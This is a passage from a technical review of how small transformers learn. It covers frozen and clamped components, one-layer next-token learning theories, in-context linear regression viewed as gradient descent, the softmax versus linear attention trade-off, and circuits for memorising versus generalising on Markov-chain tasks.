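The theorem assumes a merged key–query matrix and fixed value and output matrices that write to separate parts of the residual stream, although the paper sketches an extension to trainable value matrices. It also assumes perpendicular embeddings and uses the average gradient over unlimited data. Random starting weights lie outside the invariant set. The largest gap is that Musat and colleagues don't prove that training moves these weights towards the set, although they saw this happen in their experiments.

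### Freezing parts to see what they contribute

Freezing part of a model at random values differs from removing it, because the frozen part still transforms its input and the rest of the model can learn to use the result.

Bogoychev (2020), in *Not all parameters are born equal*, tested this on Turkish-to-English translation. The table shows BLEU scores for two sizes of transformer. BLEU measures how closely a translation matches a human translation.

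| Parts that trained | 213 million weights | 63 million weights |
|---|---|---|
| All | 24.3 | 23.9 |
| All except embeddings | 22.6 | 22.3 |
| All except attention | 22.3 | 20.5 |
| All except MLPs | 23.2 | 22.7 |
| Attention only | 21.5 | 20.0 |
| MLPs only | 20.8 | 17.5 |
| Embeddings only | 4.4 | 3.9 |

Freezing any one part of the larger model lowered its score by about two points or less. Bogoychev concluded that attention and MLPs can largely replace each other, though less so in smaller models. How much each part mattered also depended on the parts' sizes. When the larger model was given much narrower keys and queries, freezing the MLPs became more harmful than freezing attention. Frozen identity matrices gave worse results than frozen random ones, so the random transformations were useful. In language modelling, the embeddings were the most important part to train.

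In *Is Random Attention Sufficient for Sequence Modeling?*, Dong, Noci and colleagues (2025) tested two kinds of frozen attention in models based on Meta's Llama design. One model had frozen random key and query matrices. In the other, which they call MixiT, the attention pattern itself was random and fixed, so it was the same for every text. For some tasks, they also tested a third model with frozen MLPs.

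| Task | All weights train | MLPs frozen | Keys and queries frozen | Fixed random attention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retrieving a value from up to 30 pairs | 100% | 100% | 97.0% | 11.2% |
| Several lookups in a row | 99.99% | 99.9% | 96.7% | 48.6% |
| Loss on WikiText | 2.78 | – | 3.07 | 3.73 |
| Loss on FineWeb-Edu (educational web text) | 3.05 | – | 3.16 | 4.08 |
| Adding ten-digit numbers | 98.6% | – | 100% | 100% |
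| Checking whether brackets balance | 95.8% | – | 97.4% | 96.2% |
| Judging whether reviews are positive | 90.6% | – | 90.9% | 92.6% |
| Random facts stored, in bits per trained weight | 2.98 | 1.13 | 2.25 | 2.18 |

With key and query matrices frozen at random values, the model still formed induction heads. This is possible because match scores also depend on the token vectors, and the embeddings and earlier layers can learn to produce vectors that give useful scores. With a fixed attention pattern, the model failed at retrieval but still did well at arithmetic and at classifying reviews, so those two tasks don't require attention that depends on the text.

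Dong and colleagues describe the model with frozen keys and queries as competitive at language modelling. That is fair for FineWeb-Edu, but on WikiText the model's perplexity (the exponential of the loss) was about a third higher than the standard model's. Its retrieval accuracy also fell sooner as the number of pairs grew. Dong and colleagues prove that a single layer with an MLP and frozen random keys and queries can approximate any continuous function of the preceding tokens, over a bounded range of inputs. The theorem sets no limit on the number of heads, which can matter a great deal when attention is fixed. *Training Dynamics of Transformers on Unbounded Inputs* proves that in its string task, where the embeddings are also fixed, d heads with suitable fixed attention are enough, but well under √d heads are too few, at least if the output weights stay moderate in size.

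MLPs appear to store most of the facts, since freezing them lowered memorisation scores the most. The comparison with the standard model is inexact, because that model recalled every fact and might have been able to store more.

Frozen models can also fail because their random values are badly scaled. An earlier design, the random transformer, trains only the embeddings and the output layer. Dong and colleagues found that it added ten-digit numbers perfectly with two layers but got only about 23% right with eight or 16. In the deeper versions, the vectors for different tokens became more and more alike. Their own model, with random attention scaled to prevent this, scored 100% at all three depths. It also trained its MLPs, so the scaling may not explain the whole difference. Still, a low score from a frozen model doesn't by itself show that the frozen part needs training.

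### Holding part of a circuit fixed during training

Freezing can also show why a skill appears suddenly. In *What needs to go right for an induction head?*, Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2024) trained a two-layer attention-only transformer on sequences of two labelled images followed by a third from the same class as one of the first two. The labels change at random between sequences, so the model has to look up the answer in the prompt. The loss first settled at ln 2 (about 0.69) because the model was guessing between the two labels, then dropped suddenly as induction heads formed.

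The explanation begins with a model that learns three vectors whose product has to match a target. When all three train from small values, the loss plateaus and then drops sharply. Fixing one vector at its final value shortens the plateau, and fixing two makes the loss fall smoothly from the start, because the remaining vector doesn't need any other to grow first. A sudden drop can therefore come from parts that would each learn smoothly if the others were already in place.

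To look for such parts in the transformer, the researchers first tried copying the first layer's weights from a fully trained model. This gave misleading results because the second layer learned much faster if the copied weights came from a model that had started from the same random weights. A first layer can write its information into the residual stream in many equivalent ways, and the second layer's starting weights suit some of them better than others.

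Singh and colleagues fixed what parts of the model computed instead of their weights, a method they call clamping. For example, they made a first-layer head attend perfectly to the previous token from the start of training, while the rest of the model still had to learn. The loss still plateaued and then dropped, much as it did in the ordinary model, so learning to attend to the previous token can't be the only cause of this pattern.

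With the whole first-layer computation clamped, the drop in loss took about 75,000 training iterations instead of 200,000. The loss fell smoothly when only the copying of the label was left to learn, and almost smoothly when only the matching of the current image to the earlier one was left. The researchers conclude that the first layer, the matching and the copying slow each other's learning. Earlier work had paid little attention to copying, which many considered easy.

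Observing the parts during ordinary training would not have separated them so clearly. When the researchers replaced the matching in saved versions of the ordinary model with perfect matching, the copying also seemed to improve suddenly, because in that model it had not improved until the other parts developed.

Clamping also showed why certain data delays the induction head. More image classes slowed only the matching, while more labels slowed only the copying. Without clamping, both changes delayed the drop in loss.

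Clamping the first layer makes the task somewhat easier, because the current token and the copied previous token reach the second layer separately instead of added together. The model is also very small, with vectors of length 64. Singh and colleagues expect that clamped parts of larger models might learn quickly enough to make such experiments practical, since each isolated part learned much faster than the whole circuit.

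## What do one-layer models show about learning to predict the next token?

A one-layer transformer without an MLP cannot form induction heads, but it can learn which words tend to follow each other and which earlier words help predict the next one. Three studies have worked out how this learning proceeds. Two use artificial sequences and follow training through several stages. The third uses natural text, but its theory covers only the first few training steps. In all three, the output weights learn before attention does.

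### Attention narrows, then almost stops changing

*Scan and Snap* (Tian, Wang and colleagues, 2023) uses sequences in which the order of the earlier tokens doesn't matter. The next token determines the current token and the probabilities of the earlier tokens. Suppose the current token is always "the", and the next token is either "sea" or "moon". The earlier tokens are "boat", "fish" and "and" when the next token is "sea", and "rocket", "star" and "and" when it is "moon". Tian and colleagues call "and" a common token because it occurs with more than one next token. They call "boat", "fish", "rocket" and "star" distinct tokens because each occurs with only one.

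The model has two trainable tables, both starting at zero. One holds the attention scores. The other, the decoder, sets how much each attended token raises the score of each possible next token. The analysis assumes that the model has no position vectors, that the sequences are extremely long and that the decoder learns much faster than attention. In a very long sequence, each token's share of the text equals its probability. Because the attention scores start at zero, a token that makes up 30% of the text starts with 30% of the attention.

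The decoder soon links "boat" with "sea" and "rocket" with "moon". It links "and" with both "sea" and "moon", so attending to "and" does little to help the model choose between them. The attention scores of distinct tokens, such as "boat" and "rocket", therefore rise. Tian and colleagues prove that the score of a common token, such as "and", falls if it is the only common token. If there are several, the proof requires further conditions.

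Among the distinct tokens, attention increasingly favours those that occur most often. A token's score rises at a rate that depends on the square of its current weight, so a token that starts ahead pulls further ahead. If "boat" makes up 30% of the "sea" texts and "fish" makes up 20%, "boat" starts with ρ₀ = 1.5 times as much attention. Later the ratio ρ follows

ρ² − 1 = (ρ₀² − 1) e^(2z)

where z is how much the score of "boat" has risen. The ratio is 3.2 when z reaches 1 and 8.3 when z reaches 2. The rarest distinct tokens lose their attention first, and this gradual elimination is the "scan" of the title.

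The "snap" is a sharp slowdown in attention's learning. Attention learns from the prediction error, passed back through the decoder. This signal grows at first as the decoder's weights grow, then fades as the predictions improve. It also weakens as common tokens lose attention, because the contexts of "sea" and "moon" then overlap less. With K possible next tokens, a vocabulary of M tokens and a decoder step size of η, the fast phase lasts until about step K ln M/η, and the slow phase has begun by roughly twice that step.

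For 10 next tokens, a vocabulary of 1,000 and step sizes of 0.5, these are steps 138 and 276. During the fast phase, taking ten times as many steps raises the upper limit on e^(2z) about tenfold, but going from step 276 to step 2,760 raises it by only about 24%. Attention then changes so slowly that it looks frozen, although the gradient never reaches zero. These formulas are approximate and assume a single common token and the same current token in every sequence.

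The learning rates affect how attention is distributed across tokens. In an experiment with two next tokens and a vocabulary of 30, equal rates led attention to concentrate on the most frequent distinct tokens. When the decoder learned ten times faster, training converged sooner and attention stayed more spread out, as the theory predicts. But with Adam, attention settled on different subsets of the distinct tokens depending on the learning rate, so the preference for frequent tokens may not carry over to language models trained with Adam.

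Tian and colleagues also trained one-layer and three-layer models on WikiText with stochastic gradient descent. Attention in the first layer became concentrated and then froze, even though the learning rate stayed the same. This fits the theory but doesn't show that the fading error signal was the cause.

The snap does not appear in *JoMA*, the follow-up by Tian and colleagues, because they hold the average error signal constant, and the fading of that signal is what causes the snap. Instead, attention keeps narrowing when the MLP is linear, and narrows and then widens again when it is nonlinear.

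### Attention focuses on the most frequent token, then spreads out again

*Focus and Dilution* derives the order of learning instead of assuming that the output side learns faster. Chen and colleagues start all the weights, including the embeddings, at small random values. Their data is a Markov chain, so the next token depends only on the current one, which repeats with probability λ. In their synthetic experiments, the four tokens have overall frequencies of 75%, 19%, 5% and 1%.

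If λ is one half, token 1, the most common, follows itself with probability 0.875 but follows token 2 with probability 0.375. To predict well, the model has to distinguish these cases.

In the first stage, the embeddings and output weights grow while attention barely changes. As in a deep linear network, two small matrices multiplied together learn the strongest pattern first, which here is how common each token is overall. All the embeddings turn in the same direction, and those of more frequent tokens become longer. The model then approaches a critical point where it predicts token 1 with probability 0.75, whatever the current token is.

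At this critical point, any small key and query weights grow exponentially. When the current token is token 1, attending more to token 1 improves the prediction, because it raises the probability that token 1 comes next. When the current token is a rarer one, attending less to token 1 would improve the prediction. But all the embeddings point in the same direction, so a higher match score for one current token means a higher score for all of them. Token 1 is the current token three quarters of the time, so its effect on the weights outweighs that of the other tokens.

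Chen and colleagues focus on this second stage and prove that the match score between two tokens becomes proportional to the product of their frequencies. If the constant of proportionality is 4, the share of attention that token 1 gives to token 1 rises from 75% to about 95%, and the share that token 2 gives to token 1 rises from 75% to about 82%.

In the third stage, dilution, the growing attention changes the embeddings in turn, moving token 1's embedding in the opposite direction from the others. In the experiment, the rarer tokens' embeddings became shorter, which lowered their match scores and made them attend less to token 1, while token 1 kept attending to itself. The model could now distinguish token 1 from the rest, but its embeddings still lay along one line.

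The fourth stage requires the rarer tokens to differ in frequency. If they were all equally common, the model could get stuck at another critical point, with nothing to push the embeddings off the line. For a vocabulary of three tokens, Chen and colleagues show that a small difference in frequency, δ, creates a push away from the line that grows at a rate proportional to δ, while any instability it creates along the line grows at a rate of at most order δ². New embedding directions then appear, and the cycle starts again with token 2 in the role of token 1.

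The loss curve shows these stages because training slows near each critical point and then leaves it abruptly. With λ at one half, the loss starts at ln 4, or 1.39, and is 0.73 when the model predicts the overall frequencies. The best possible loss is 0.55, so most of the improvement comes before attention improves the predictions.

The average loss over all sequences mostly reflects those that end in token 1. When the model predicts overall frequencies, the loss for these sequences is 0.51, close to the best possible 0.46. The loss for sequences that end in token 2 is still 1.19, compared with a best possible 0.80. Chen and colleagues plot the loss separately for each last token, which makes the later stages easier to see.

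The researchers observed in experiments that training moves from one critical point to the next, but they did not prove it. They also trained the same simplified model on WikiText and on TinyStories, a collection of short stories in simple English. In a WikiText example, attention from the token "continue" was spread out at first, then focused on whitespace, spread out again and finally focused on "continue" itself.

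That final focus probably arises partly because the model has no residual stream. Without this direct path, the model can use the current token only by attending to it. The tests on real text used the same model, so they don't show whether the cycle would still occur if the direct path were restored.

### The first gradient steps on natural text

*How Do Transformers Learn to Associate Tokens* (Im, Oh and colleagues, 2026) studies a transformer with no MLP and one merged key–query matrix per layer. The model keeps the residual stream and position information, and all its weights are trained together on natural text. The theory applies to models with one or more layers, but only at the start of training.

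A tiny example shows what the first step does. Take the text "the cat sat the cat sat the cat the cat sat", which contains ten pairs of neighbouring words. With all weights at zero, the model gives each of the three words a probability of one third. One step of gradient descent with step size η then sets each output weight to η times

Bᵢⱼ = (share of pairs that are i followed by j) − (share of pairs that start with i)/n

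where n is the size of the vocabulary, here 3. The second term is how often the pair would occur if every word were equally likely to follow i.

| Current word | Next word "the" | Next word "cat" | Next word "sat" |
|---|---|---|---|
| the | −0.133 | 0.267 | −0.133 |
| cat | −0.033 | −0.133 | 0.167 |
| sat | 0.133 | −0.067 | −0.067 |

"Cat" follows "the" in four of the ten pairs, so the entry for that pair is 0.4 − 0.4/3 = 0.267. With a step size of 0.1, the probability of "cat" after "the" rises from 0.333 to 0.342. Early learning favours frequent words. "The" follows "sat" as reliably as "cat" follows "the", but the entry for "sat" and "the" is half as large because "sat" is half as common as "the".

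Only the output weights change in this step, because the other gradients contain weights that are still zero. The value weights start to change in the second step and attention in the third. After s steps,

output weights ≈ sη B

value weights ≈ ½ s(s − 1) η² (BΦ)ᵀ

attention weights ≈ (1/24) s(s − 1)(s − 2)(3s − 1) η⁴ Q

These are leading-term approximations. The exact weights also contain higher-order terms in sη, which are negligible while sη is small enough. The matrices B, Φ and Q depend only on the training text, so researchers can calculate them without training a model.

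Im and colleagues build all the weights from three basic statistics:

- The bigram mapping B records which words directly follow which. In TinyStories, "red" goes with "truck" and "ball".
- The context mapping Φ records which words appear anywhere earlier in the text when a given word comes next. "Fish" goes with "pond" and "lake".
- The interchangeability mapping BᵀB is high for two words that tend to follow the same words, such as "happy" and "sad".

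The output weights use only the bigram mapping, while the value weights combine bigrams with context. Together, they make attention to "pond" raise the scores of words that appear in texts about ponds, such as "fish", and of words interchangeable with those. The matrix Q is built from the same statistics and makes a word attend to earlier words that, through the value and output weights, would help predict the next word. At the start of training, the formulas are the same for every layer.

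### How long the approximation lasts

For sequences of T tokens and a model with L layers, the theorem covers at most

s = (1/η) · min( 5/(8√T), 1/(12L) )

steps. The main experiment used 200 tokens, three layers and a step size of 0.005, which gives five steps. Even then, the theorem says little about attention. After five steps, the error it allows in the attention weights is hundreds of times larger than the predicted weights themselves.

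The experiments are more encouraging. Im and colleagues trained the model on TinyStories with a vocabulary of 3,000 words and measured the cosine similarity between the learned and predicted weights. A similarity of 1 means the weights point in the same direction, regardless of size. The similarity stayed above 0.998 through 100 passes over the data, about 3,200 steps. A version with a vocabulary of 10,000 word pieces gave similar results over ten passes.

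With a step size ten times larger, the similarity was still at least 0.9 after 30 passes and above 0.7 after 100. By then, the loss had fallen from 8.00 to 5.35. A loss of 8.00 is equivalent to guessing evenly among 3,000 words, and 5.35 to giving the correct word a probability of about 1 in 210, so the model still predicted poorly. The formulas describe the direction of learning for much longer than the theorem guarantees, but not until the model writes good text.

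The researchers then removed the predicted component from one weight matrix at a time. Removing it from the output matrix raised the loss from 5.35 to 8.29, slightly worse than guessing. Removing it from a single layer's value matrix raised the loss to between 6.19 and 6.53, while removing it from a single layer's attention matrix raised it to 5.36 at most. The predicted attention patterns were present in the weights, but they had almost no effect on the model's predictions yet.

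Im and colleagues ran a test on Pythia-1.4B, a real language model with saved versions from throughout its training. Because it has MLPs and many heads, they couldn't compare its weights with the formulas directly. Instead, they passed each token through the model by itself and compared the similarities between tokens in the model with those predicted from 100,000 samples of web text. Early in training, the two agreed strongly for the token representations in every layer, and for attention in every layer except the first. The agreement later declined, starting with the earlier layers. However, other accounts of early training in which the model also learns word statistics first could predict the same similarities.

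### How the assumptions affect the conclusions

| | Tian and colleagues, *Scan and Snap* | Chen and colleagues | Im and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data in the theory | Artificial, with no word order | Artificial, next token depends only on the current one | Natural text |
| Sequence length | Infinite | Infinite | Finite |
| Token embeddings | Fixed, at right angles | Trained | Fixed, at right angles |
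| Starting weights | Zero | Small and random | Zero, or small and random |
| Residual stream | No | No | Yes |
| Why the output side learns first | Assumed | Follows from the small starting weights | Follows from the small starting weights |
| Part of training covered | Until attention nearly stops changing | One cycle of focus and dilution | The first few steps |

The best-supported shared finding is that attention starts learning late, although the explanation depends on small starting weights. *Training Dynamics of Transformers on Unbounded Inputs* reports the same order in its string task when both parts train together.

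*Scan and Snap* and *Focus and Dilution* give seemingly conflicting accounts of how attention to frequent tokens changes during training. In *Scan and Snap*, a word like "the" should lose attention from the start because it occurs before many different next words. In *Focus and Dilution*, the most frequent token first gains attention from every other token and later loses some of it. The difference comes largely from the embeddings. *Scan and Snap* uses fixed embeddings at right angles, which let the model adjust the attention between each pair of tokens separately. In *Focus and Dilution*, the embeddings all point the same way, so the attention scores rise together.

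The embeddings also determine what the model learns first. In *Focus and Dilution*, the model first learns only how often each token occurs, because the embeddings have to develop along with the output weights. In the theory of Im and colleagues, every word has its own direction from the start, so the model begins learning all the word pairs in the first training step.

Tian and colleagues found in *JoMA* that embeddings in trained models such as Pythia and LLaMA are nearly at right angles to each other. This supports the assumption for trained models, but the embeddings could still have been nearly parallel early in training. Exact right angles between all embeddings, which Wu and colleagues also assume, are impossible in language models because their vocabularies are larger than their embedding widths.

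*Training Dynamics of Large State-Transition Models* (2026) removes this assumption for the simplest case, in which the input is a single token and attention is unnecessary. The embeddings train from random starting values, and their width only has to grow with the square root of the vocabulary size. The theorem guarantees that the model achieves at least seven eighths of the possible improvement over uniform guessing during almost all of training. The proof assumes that a relatively small number of patterns can describe the true next-token probabilities. It is still unknown whether attention would behave as in *Scan and Snap* with such embeddings.

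Some conclusions depend on the artificial data, such as the sharp division between common and distinct tokens. In a large body of text, few words occur before only one next word. *JoMA* replaces the division with a graded measure that multiplies how often a token occurs by how well it predicts the output, so the general tendency doesn't require a sharp division.

A more serious limitation of *Scan and Snap* is that it ignores word order. In *Towards Understanding Transformers in Learning Random Walks* (2025), a one-layer transformer learns to attend to the state from which the next step of a random walk starts. That state is useful because of its position in the sequence, and the model in *Scan and Snap* has no information about position. The critical point where training gets stuck in *Focus and Dilution* is also artificial, because it requires several tokens with exactly the same frequency.

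Im and colleagues' formulas don't depend on artificial data. A different text changes the entries of B, Φ and Q, but not how the weights are built from them. But their theory doesn't cover the later stages that the other two studies describe, when attention has grown strong enough to change the predictions.

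## What do small models show about learning from examples in the prompt?

Suppose a prompt contains the pairs (1, 2) and (2, 4), followed by the number 3. A model that answers 6 has found the rule y = 2x without changing its weights. This task, in-context linear regression, is the standard one in theories of in-context learning. Each training prompt has a new rule, so the model can't memorise a single rule and has to learn how to find it from the examples.

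### Attention as a step of gradient descent

One way to find the rule is to start with the guess w = 0 and take a single step of gradient descent on the examples in the prompt. If the loss is half the average squared error on N examples, a step of size η gives

w = (η/N) Σᵢ yᵢxᵢ

and the prediction for a new input z is

ŷ = wz = (η/N) Σᵢ yᵢ(xᵢz)

A linear attention head can compute the result of this gradient descent step exactly. The query is z, the keys are the inputs xᵢ and the values are the outputs yᵢ, so each match score is xᵢz. The head multiplies each score by yᵢ, adds up the results and divides by N. The step size η is part of the head's weights. The head performs this step each time the model reads a prompt, separately from the gradient descent that trains the model. Von Oswald and colleagues wrote down weights that make a linear attention layer perform this step, and found that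 trained models make similar predictions.

For the examples (1, 2) and (2, 4), the products yx are 2 and 8, which average 5. Multiplying this average by a learned step of 0.4 gives w = 2, so the prediction for 3 is 6, which is correct.

The examples (2, 4) and (4, 8) follow the same rule, but their products average 20, so the same step size now gives w = 8 and a prediction of 24. The right step size is one divided by the average of x². That average is 2.5 for the first pair of examples and 10 for the second, so the step size should be 0.4 for the first pair and 0.1 for the second. Ordinary least squares does this division for each dataset. A single linear attention layer can't, because it only multiplies and adds the numbers in the prompt, so its step size has to suit the scale of the inputs it saw in training.

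### What training converges to

Zhang, Frei and Bartlett prove that training finds a solution of this kind. Their inputs are vectors from a normal distribution with covariance matrix Λ, and the hidden rule is a random vector. Although the loss is not convex, gradient flow from suitable small starting weights reaches the lowest possible loss. The trained model predicts

ŷ = zᵀ Γ⁻¹ (1/M) Σᵢ yᵢxᵢ

Γ = (1 + 1/N)Λ + (tr(Λ)/N) I

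where N is the number of examples in each training prompt, M is the number in the test prompt, and tr(Λ) is the sum of the input variances.

The matrix Γ⁻¹ takes the place of the step size. With a single input of variance 2.5 and very long training prompts, it is 1/2.5 = 0.4, as in the example. With 20 examples per training prompt, it is 0.364, and the prediction for 3 would be 5.45. With several inputs, the model takes smaller steps in directions where the inputs vary more. If the variances are 4 and 1, the steps are close to 0.25 and 1. This method is called preconditioned gradient descent.

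Training on short prompts leaves an error that longer test prompts can't remove. With 20 independent input features, each with variance one, and 40 examples per training prompt, training sets the step size to 1/(1 + 21/40), or about 0.66. Even with unlimited examples at test time, the model's prediction would be about 66% of the right answer.

Zhang, Frei and Bartlett also examine what happens when the test prompts differ from the training prompts. The model can handle a new rule: with the examples (1, −5) and (2, −10), the step of 0.4 gives the correct w = −5. If the true relation is nonlinear, the model approaches the best linear fit, given long enough prompts. It can also handle a new range of queries when the prompt has many examples. But the method fails when the distribution of the example inputs changes, as the prediction of 24 shows.

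Training on prompts with many different input distributions didn't fix this failure in the linear model. Larger nonlinear transformers did better, especially when trained on such varied prompts. The failure therefore comes at least partly from the simplified architecture, and a theory based on linear attention would overstate how fragile in-context regression is.

### The path to the solution

The theorem gives the end point. Mainali and Teixeira (2025), in *Exact Learning Dynamics of In-Context Learning in Linear Transformers*, solve for the whole path in a similar model whose outputs are vectors. For each direction of the input, let p be the value weight and q the key–query weight. They follow

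τ dp/dt = q(1 − cpq)

τ dq/dt = p(1 − cpq)

where c is close to the input variance s in that direction when prompts are long. These are the equations of a two-layer linear network in a new setting, and the product pq again follows an S-shaped curve.

The time constant for learning a direction is inversely proportional to the square of that direction's variance, so the model learns a direction with variance 4 about 16 times as fast as one with variance 1. With several outputs, each direction also has its own value weight, so the loss falls in stages even though the key and query matrices are merged.

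The solution depends on the convenient assumptions that the hidden rules and the model's weights line up with the directions in which the inputs vary, and that p and q start out equal.

Mainali and Teixeira then looked for signs of staged learning in attention-only softmax models with one to four layers. They tracked the effective rank of the weight matrices, which measures how many directions carry most of a matrix's strength. Two directions of equal strength give an effective rank of 2, while two with strengths of 9 and 1 give about 1.4. If strong directions grow first, the effective rank should dip and then recover.

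It dipped in the models with two or more layers, around the time in-context learning appeared, and most clearly in the key–query matrices. The one-layer model, which failed at the task, showed no dip. In a transformer that grokked modular arithmetic, the directions of the weights settled late, around when the model began to get new problems right.

These resemblances are qualitative. The linear theory makes a more specific prediction, that learning time depends on the square of the variance, but the experiments on softmax models didn't test it. Many kinds of staged learning could produce a dip in effective rank.

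### Softmax needs two heads for the same step

He, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Linear Regression Demystified*, trained one-layer softmax models on prompts of 40 noisy examples, with inputs of five numbers each. They used Adam and ordinary random starting weights. Early in training, the part of each head's key–query matrix that compares inputs became diagonal, with the same number ω all along the diagonal. The match score is then ω times the dot product of the example's input and the query. Each head also came to copy only the outputs y, multiplied by a number μ. Two numbers thus describe each head:

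ŷ = Σₕ μₕ Σᵢ aₕᵢyᵢ, where aₕᵢ = exp(ωₕxᵢ · z) / Σⱼ exp(ωₕxⱼ · z)

In the two-head model, the heads became opposites, with ω at about 0.13 and −0.13 and μ at about 3.5 and −3.5. The positive head gives slightly more weight to examples that point the same way as the query, and the negative head to those that point the other way. Each head returns roughly the average of y, plus or minus a small term that depends on the query. Subtracting one from the other cancels the average and leaves

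ŷ ≈ (2ωμ/L) Σᵢ yᵢ(xᵢ − x̄) · z

where L is the number of examples, x̄ is their average input, and ω and μ are the positive head's numbers. This is a gradient step of size 2ωμ on centred inputs, which He and colleagues call debiased gradient descent.

If the prompt contains the examples (1, 2) and (−1, −2) and the query 3, a model with ω = ±0.1 and μ = ±5 has a step size of 1. The positive head's scores are 0.3 and −0.3, which give attention weights of 0.65 and 0.35 and an average output of 0.58. The negative head's average output is −0.58. The prediction is 5 × 0.58 + (−5) × (−0.58), which comes to 5.83 if the averages aren't rounded first, close to the correct 6. With ω = ±0.01 and μ = ±50, the prediction would be 5.998.

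The inputs in this example average zero, as they nearly do in a long training prompt. For the pairs (1, 2) and (2, 4), subtracting the means would cut the average product from 5 to 0.5 and ruin the prediction.

A single head cannot cancel the average of y, so with a small ω and μ = 10, a chance average of 0.3 would add 3 to every prediction. Training instead gave the one-head model an ω of about 0.52 and a μ of about 1.42. The model predicts a scaled average of the example outputs, with more weight on those whose inputs resemble the query, a method called kernel regression.

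He and colleagues derive an approximate formula for the loss once the diagonal pattern is in place:

loss ≈ σ² + (1 − Σₕ μₕωₕ)² + ((1 + σ²)/L) Σₕ Σₖ μₕμₖ exp(dωₕωₖ)

d is the number of entries in each input, and σ² is the noise variance (0.1 in the experiments). For these settings, the formula gives a minimum error beyond the noise of about 0.12 for a pair of opposite heads and 0.27 for a single head, compared with 1 for always predicting zero.

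The formula also explains how the pairs form. While the weights are small, gradient flow is approximately

dμₕ/dt = 2(1 − CS)ωₕ − B Σₖ μₖ

dωₕ/dt = 2(1 − CS)μₕ

where S = Σₕ μₕωₕ is the total step size, C = 1 + (1 + σ²)d/L and B = 2(1 + σ²)/L. The first term in each equation pushes ω and μ towards the same sign. The last term pushes the sum of all the μ towards zero, so some heads must become negative. The total step size settles near 1/C, or 0.88, and the trained two-head model had 0.89. Later in training, smaller terms that these equations leave out make the positive and negative heads equally sharp.

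A model with four heads learned the same predictor as one with two. In one run, two heads shared the negative role and another became inactive. Extra heads did not help on this task, though they do on tasks with several patterns to attend to.

The equations start from the diagonal pattern, which He and colleagues observed in experiments but didn't derive from random weights. The best possible predictor here is a tuned form of ridge regression, which adapts to each prompt's inputs. For large models with the same noise and the same ratio of inputs to examples, their theorem shows that the error of debiased gradient descent is at most about 2.1 times the best possible error.

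### What dropping the softmax costs

Linear attention suits regression because one linear head can do what takes two softmax heads. But in experiments by He and colleagues, which trained models on prompts of 40 examples, the error of linear attention began to rise beyond 40 examples, while the softmax models kept improving with up to 100. Their linear model divides by 40 however many examples the prompt contains, so 80 examples double its effective step size. The linear model of Zhang, Frei and Bartlett avoids this problem by dividing by the actual number of examples.

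The exponential is not essential for regression either. He and colleagues replaced it with other functions, including 1 + tanh(x), but still divided by the sum over all examples. The heads in the two-head models again formed opposite pairs, and the models had similar step sizes and the same ability to handle longer prompts.

Removing the softmax hurts performance more when the model has to find one particular token. Suppose the right token has a match score of 2 and ten others each have a score of 1. Linear attention gives the right token 2/12 of the total weight, or 17%, and multiplying all the scores by five doesn't change that share. Softmax gives it 21%, but multiplying the scores by five raises that to 94%.

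Duranthon, Marion and colleagues (2026) study one such task, single-location regression, in *Statistical Advantage of Softmax Attention*. The output depends on one token whose position varies. They show that with unlimited training data, softmax attention reaches the lowest possible error and linear attention cannot. With limited data, softmax attention is no longer optimal but still consistently outperforms linear attention. Results about linear attention are therefore a better guide to how models combine many examples than to how they look one up.

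Softmax also has an advantage in classification. Zhang and Cao (2026), in *Transformers Efficiently Perform In-Context Logistic Regression via Normalized Gradient Descent*, consider labels of 1 and −1 and multiply each input by its label, giving zᵢ = yᵢxᵢ. A rule θ classifies example i correctly when θ · zᵢ is positive. If the loss is the average of exp(−θ · zᵢ), then its gradient divided by the loss is

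−Σᵢ aᵢzᵢ, where aᵢ = exp(−θ · zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(−θ · zⱼ)

The aᵢ are softmax attention weights, so a softmax head can compute this exactly. If θ = 1 and the two examples have z = 2 and z = −1, the second example, which is misclassified, gets 95% of the attention. Each additional layer can take another step. Zhang and Cao prove that a single layer trained to imitate one step of plain gradient descent learns this normalised version instead. They then apply the trained layer repeatedly to take several steps.

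### Memorising or generalising

The regression studies above mostly assume an unlimited supply of new rules. With a limited number, a model could instead memorise the rules and use the prompt only to recognise which one applies. Language models can likewise store answers in their weights or take them from the context.

In *The Mechanistic Basis of Data Dependence and Abrupt Learning* (2024, first posted in 2023), Reddy used an in-context classification task to study which features of the data and architecture favour each option. Earlier experiments had linked in-context learning to properties of natural language such as burstiness, the tendency of words to appear in clusters.

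Later work made the choice easier to measure by training transformers on a fixed number, K, of Markov chains. Each chain has its own probabilities for moving from one state to the next. The model sees a sequence from one chain and predicts the next state. *Competition Dynamics Shape Algorithmic Phases of In-Context Learning* (2024) found four strategies in this setting.

| Strategy | What the model takes from the prompt | What it has stored |
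|---|---|---|
| Generalise from single states | How often each state occurs | No individual chains |
| Generalise from pairs | What followed earlier occurrences of the current state | No individual chains |
| Memorise, using single states | How often each state occurs, to recognise the chain | Each chain's table |
| Memorise, using pairs | Which states follow which, to recognise the chain | Each chain's table |

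For the sequence "A B A B C A", the first strategy gives A a probability of one half, because three of the six states are A. The second gives B the highest probability, because B followed both earlier As. For the last strategy, suppose the model has memorised two equally likely chains. A leads to B with probability 0.9 in the first chain and 0.2 in the second, and the chains otherwise agree. The two moves from A to B in the prompt make the first chain about 95% likely, so the model gives B a probability of 0.87. Memorising works with a shorter prompt than generalising from pairs, but only for chains the model has seen in training.

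*Competition Dynamics* concludes that in-context learning is a mixture of algorithms, and that claims about it may not hold in every setting. *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* describes the memorising and generalising strategies as Bayesian predictors with different starting assumptions. The memorising strategy assumes the task is one seen in training, while the generalising strategy allows any task from the underlying distribution.

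### Two circuits for the same prompt

In *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers* (*Physical Review X*, November 2026), Gibson, Cui and Reddy worked out how a small transformer carries out these strategies. Their model has a width of 64 and two layers, each with attention and an MLP. The chains have ten states. To trace the circuits, they replaced the signal along one connection at a time with its average and measured how much the predictions changed.

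Generalising from pairs uses an induction head, which here averages what followed all the earlier occurrences of the current state.

Memorising from pairs works differently:

1. First-layer attention brings each state together with the one before it.
2. The first MLP turns each pair into a vector.
3. Second-layer attention averages these vectors over the whole sequence, without looking for matches.
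4. The second MLP combines the average with the current state and outputs the probabilities for that chain.

Gibson and colleagues call the average a task vector. They took the task vector from a sequence from one chain and inserted it into the model while the model processed a sequence from another. The model then predicted according to the first chain, which is strong evidence that the vector determines which table the second MLP uses.

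This circuit needs its MLPs. If the first step just added a vector for each state to one for the state before it, the average would depend only on how often each state occurs, so two chains with the same frequencies but different orders would give the same average. An attention-only model of this task can therefore show how the induction head forms, but not how it competes with this circuit.

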